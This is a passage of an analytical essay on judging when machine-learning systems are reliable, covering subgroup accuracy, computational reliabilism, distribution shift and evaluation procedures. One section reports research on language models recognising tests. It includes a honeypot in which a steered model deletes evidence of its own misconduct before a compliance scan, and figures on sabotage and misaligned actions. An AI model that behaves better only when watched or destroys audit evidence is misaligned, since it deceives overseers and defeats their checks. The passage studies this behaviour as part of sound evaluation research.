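The generality problem concerns which type of process produced a belief. Measuring how reliable that process is also requires deciding which inputs to count. According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Buijsman argued in 2023 that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances close to the actual case.

Buijsman starts from the fact that almost no machine-learning system is reliable over all possible inputs. Most possible images are meaningless static, which a classifier will usually label anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. One vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people seem justified in believing such systems on the inputs they handle well. In a well-known case, software that classified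 faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and only 65.3% accurate for the group it served worst. An average over everyone would understate how far to trust the software for white men and overstate it for the worst-served group.

Buijsman rejects the reply that the software uses a different process for each group. He is mainly concerned with a person who believes whatever the system outputs, and that person does the same thing every time. He adds that the system also follows the same steps for every input. This doesn't hold for every system, since network B shows that a fixed network can contain branches. But his conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because network A has a reliable range and an unreliable one without any branch.

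He limits the range to inputs and contents similar to the actual ones. To judge whether a network is right that a picture shows a hammer, we would count similar pictures that it labels "hammer", along with similar pictures of hammers that it misses. The network's success must also have an explanation other than luck, such as training that prepared it for such cases.

The range has to be reasonably large and chosen without looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise, someone who adds instead of multiplying could claim to be reliable on 2 × 2, where both give 4. Slicing too finely also produces false alarms. Suppose a network is 95% accurate everywhere, and a tester divides 1,000 inputs into 200 groups of five. By chance alone, four or five groups will have an accuracy of 60% or less. If each group contains only one input, every group will score either zero or 100%, and the tester can't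 use any of those scores to predict how the network will do on the next input.

Similarity is the weak point of the proposal. Two pictures can have nearly identical pixel values even though the network gives them different answers, and the mixed animal in the cat-and-dog example is equally far from both kinds of training picture. Buijsman admits that setting the size of the range involves a trade-off. Interpretability could help by showing which inputs the network processes in the same way, but nobody has yet shown that groups defined this way predict accuracy better than groups based on visible properties.

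### Evidence from outside and inside the network

Some philosophers think a user doesn't need to know what happens inside a network. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. The evidence that an algorithm is reliable comes from reliability indicators outside it, which Durán divides into technical performance, scientific practice (such as the use of expert knowledge and established theories) and scrutiny by a wider community.

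His best example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC-ROC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with random labels, it performed at chance, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. A complete account of how the network works might show that it relied on the curve of the mouth or the distance between the eyes. This still wouldn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because the justification requires knowledge about crime that neither the network nor the account contains.

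Outside evidence can also identify a group that needs its own evaluation. An AI system called BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the group behind the proposal largely agreed. The researchers based their warning on how the drug works in the body, without inspecting the system. Durán also reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. He calls such systems locally reliable.

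Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism may assume what it is meant to provide. Two of its safeguards, a history of successful use and the trust of experts, work only in a field with settled standards for using such systems. In criminal justice and medicine, machine learning is disrupting those standards, and people disagree about how much weight a judge should give an algorithm's risk estimate. Durán concedes that his indicators can conflict and that he has no general way to rank them.

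The case for internal evidence is that a network can pass its tests for a bad reason. In a standard example, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It would score well as long as the test pictures also showed wolves in snow, but someone who inspected what the network relied on would predict that it would fail on a wolf in a green field. The philosopher Duede, as summarised by Grote and colleagues, argues more broadly that we trust scientific instruments partly because we can assess the procedure that produces their readings, and that we can't do this with neural networks because they are opaque.

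The tools that explain networks can be wrong, disagree with each other or be deliberately manipulated. Even a correct explanation has limited use. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that both reproduce a phenomenon's outputs perfectly, although only one has the phenomenon's internal structure. An accurate description of each model would not show which one has that structure.

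When there are plenty of labelled inputs from actual use, measuring accuracy on them settles most practical questions, and no internal analysis could override the result. Internal evidence is more valuable before such inputs exist, because it can help evaluators decide which ones to collect. It can't detect every shift, though. In the newspaper case, only someone who knew about the new readers could have predicted the errors.

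### Accuracies that rise together

A model's accuracy on familiar data can predict its accuracy on shifted data very well, but not in every case, so separate tests may still be needed. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that, on several pairs of datasets, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after suitable rescaling. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from hospitals absent from training. In 2022, Teney and colleagues reported real datasets on which the two accuracies could move in opposite directions.

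Even a perfect line would not show that the models use one mechanism for both kinds of data. In the earlier example, a switch joins two networks, one for X-rays and one for road signs. A developer might build ever larger versions, raising accuracy on road signs from 80% to 90% to 95% and accuracy on X-rays from 60% to 75% to 82.5%. Both accuracies rise because greater size improves both networks, and the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.5, even though the networks share only the switch.

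A shared mechanism also doesn't guarantee a correlation between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on shifted ones. If we build many versions of network A whose shape and texture weights add up to 1, all of them get 100% on the training pictures. On the mixed animals, the versions with more weight on shape get 100% and those with more weight on texture get 0%.

A correlation across many models doesn't identify the mechanism inside any particular one. It can still help researchers roughly predict how a new model of a familiar type will perform after a shift they have already measured. These predictions are least trustworthy for new types of models or new shifts, which is when developers most need them.

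### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can detect that a prompt is a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, then tests and real use are different kinds of input, and more tests of the same sort will not reveal the difference in behaviour.

This concern became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested it, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure the effect. The researchers identified directions in the model's activations related to being tested. They found some with a sparse autoencoder and others by taking the difference between the activations on two opposed descriptions, such as an AI being tested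 through a simulated conversation and an AI having a real one. They then steered the model away from these directions while it responded to honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

The table shows the results for three sets of prompts.

| Test | Unaltered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
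| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| 50 prompts about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Prompts about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model works for a company and learns that a compliance scan will soon uncover its misconduct. During a maintenance window, it can delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused, but the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unaltered model hadn't mentioned a test in this case, but it may have recognised one without saying so.

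The honeypot result shows the limits of a sound statistical guarantee. If the true rate of misconduct were 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 prompts would be only about 5%, so finding none under ordinary conditions is good evidence that the rate is below 3%. But this evidence applies only while the model represents the prompts as it normally does. Changing one internal variable raised the rate well above 3% on the same prompts.

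The researchers also steered the model along ten random directions from the autoencoder and saw no misaligned actions, so not every disturbance has this effect. But the 8–9% figure is the highest from many directions, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the effect. Most directions produced misaligned actions 1–5% of the time or not at all. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without any steering, so evaluation awareness can't account for all of the newer model's improvement.

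Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. Anthropic notes that the steered model deleted files without discussing the decision, which is unusual in natural cases of misconduct. The steering directions might have carried some information about ethical behaviour as well as about tests. To check whether awareness of being tested matters without steering, the researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the relevant features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, which suggests a real but small natural effect.

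In later work, the same kind of steering made Claude Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests, according to the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

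Evaluation awareness is sensitive to wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to output a marker when it classifies a prompt as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time. Steering with vectors was less effective than stating or denying in words that the scenario was an evaluation, so a steering experiment may leave much of a model's awareness in place.

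Steering a model toward one trait can also change others. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a small OpenAI model toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it toward scheming did. Good behaviour in tests could therefore reflect a wish to please rather than a hidden plan. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. These models were trained for the task, so the result doesn't show that Claude noticed the steering, but researchers can't assume that steering goes undetected.

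In terms of the three verdicts, evaluation awareness looks most like a general variable that affects how the model responds to many requests, as persona directions do. Anthropic suggests that it might just remind the model of its ethical principles, which would require no second mechanism and no strategic deception. But the company doesn't yet understand the mechanism and leaves the search for circuits to future research. Whatever the mechanism, testing only with prompts that the model recognises as tests doesn't show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Realistic test scenarios address this directly. Steering is better used as a stress test of whether behaviour depends on awareness, because the rate of misconduct in a steered model is not an estimate of the rate in real use.

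### From an observed failure to a decision

The table gives a procedure for deciding whether a failure needs its own evaluation. Steps marked "established" are ordinary statistical or engineering practice. Steps marked "research method" rely on techniques that researchers use but that aren't yet a standard part of testing. Steps marked "inference" follow from the evidence and arguments above, but nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

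| Step | What to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failure and check that the label is correct and the input is one the network should handle. | Established |
| 2 | Describe the group by a property that doesn't depend on whether the network was right, such as fog or a third name. | Established |
| 3 | Collect new inputs from that group and score them separately. | Established |
| 4 | If the gap is large enough to matter in use, keep the separate evaluation, whatever the mechanism. | Established for reporting scores by group; inference for ignoring the mechanism |
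| 5 | If the gap is unclear or labelled inputs are scarce, run transfer tests in both directions, with a noise floor and a positive control. | Research method |
| 6 | If a shared mechanism depends on a general variable, test at several values of that variable. If the mechanism is separate, test the conditions that activate it. | Inference |
| 7 | For a language model, check whether its behaviour changes when it is less likely to recognise a test. | Research method |
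| 8 | After any repair, test both the familiar inputs and the new group again. | Established |

Step 3 uses new inputs because the original failures suggested the group, and a group chosen for its errors will look worse than it is. About 100 inputs are enough to estimate accuracy to within roughly ten percentage points. More may be needed if errors are rare but serious.

The transfer tests in step 5 will often be inconclusive, since most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues compared transferred in only one direction. When a test is inconclusive, it is safer to treat the mechanism as separate and give it its own evaluation. This may take some unnecessary labelling and computing time, but without it an overall score of 95% can hide an accuracy of 19% on some inputs.
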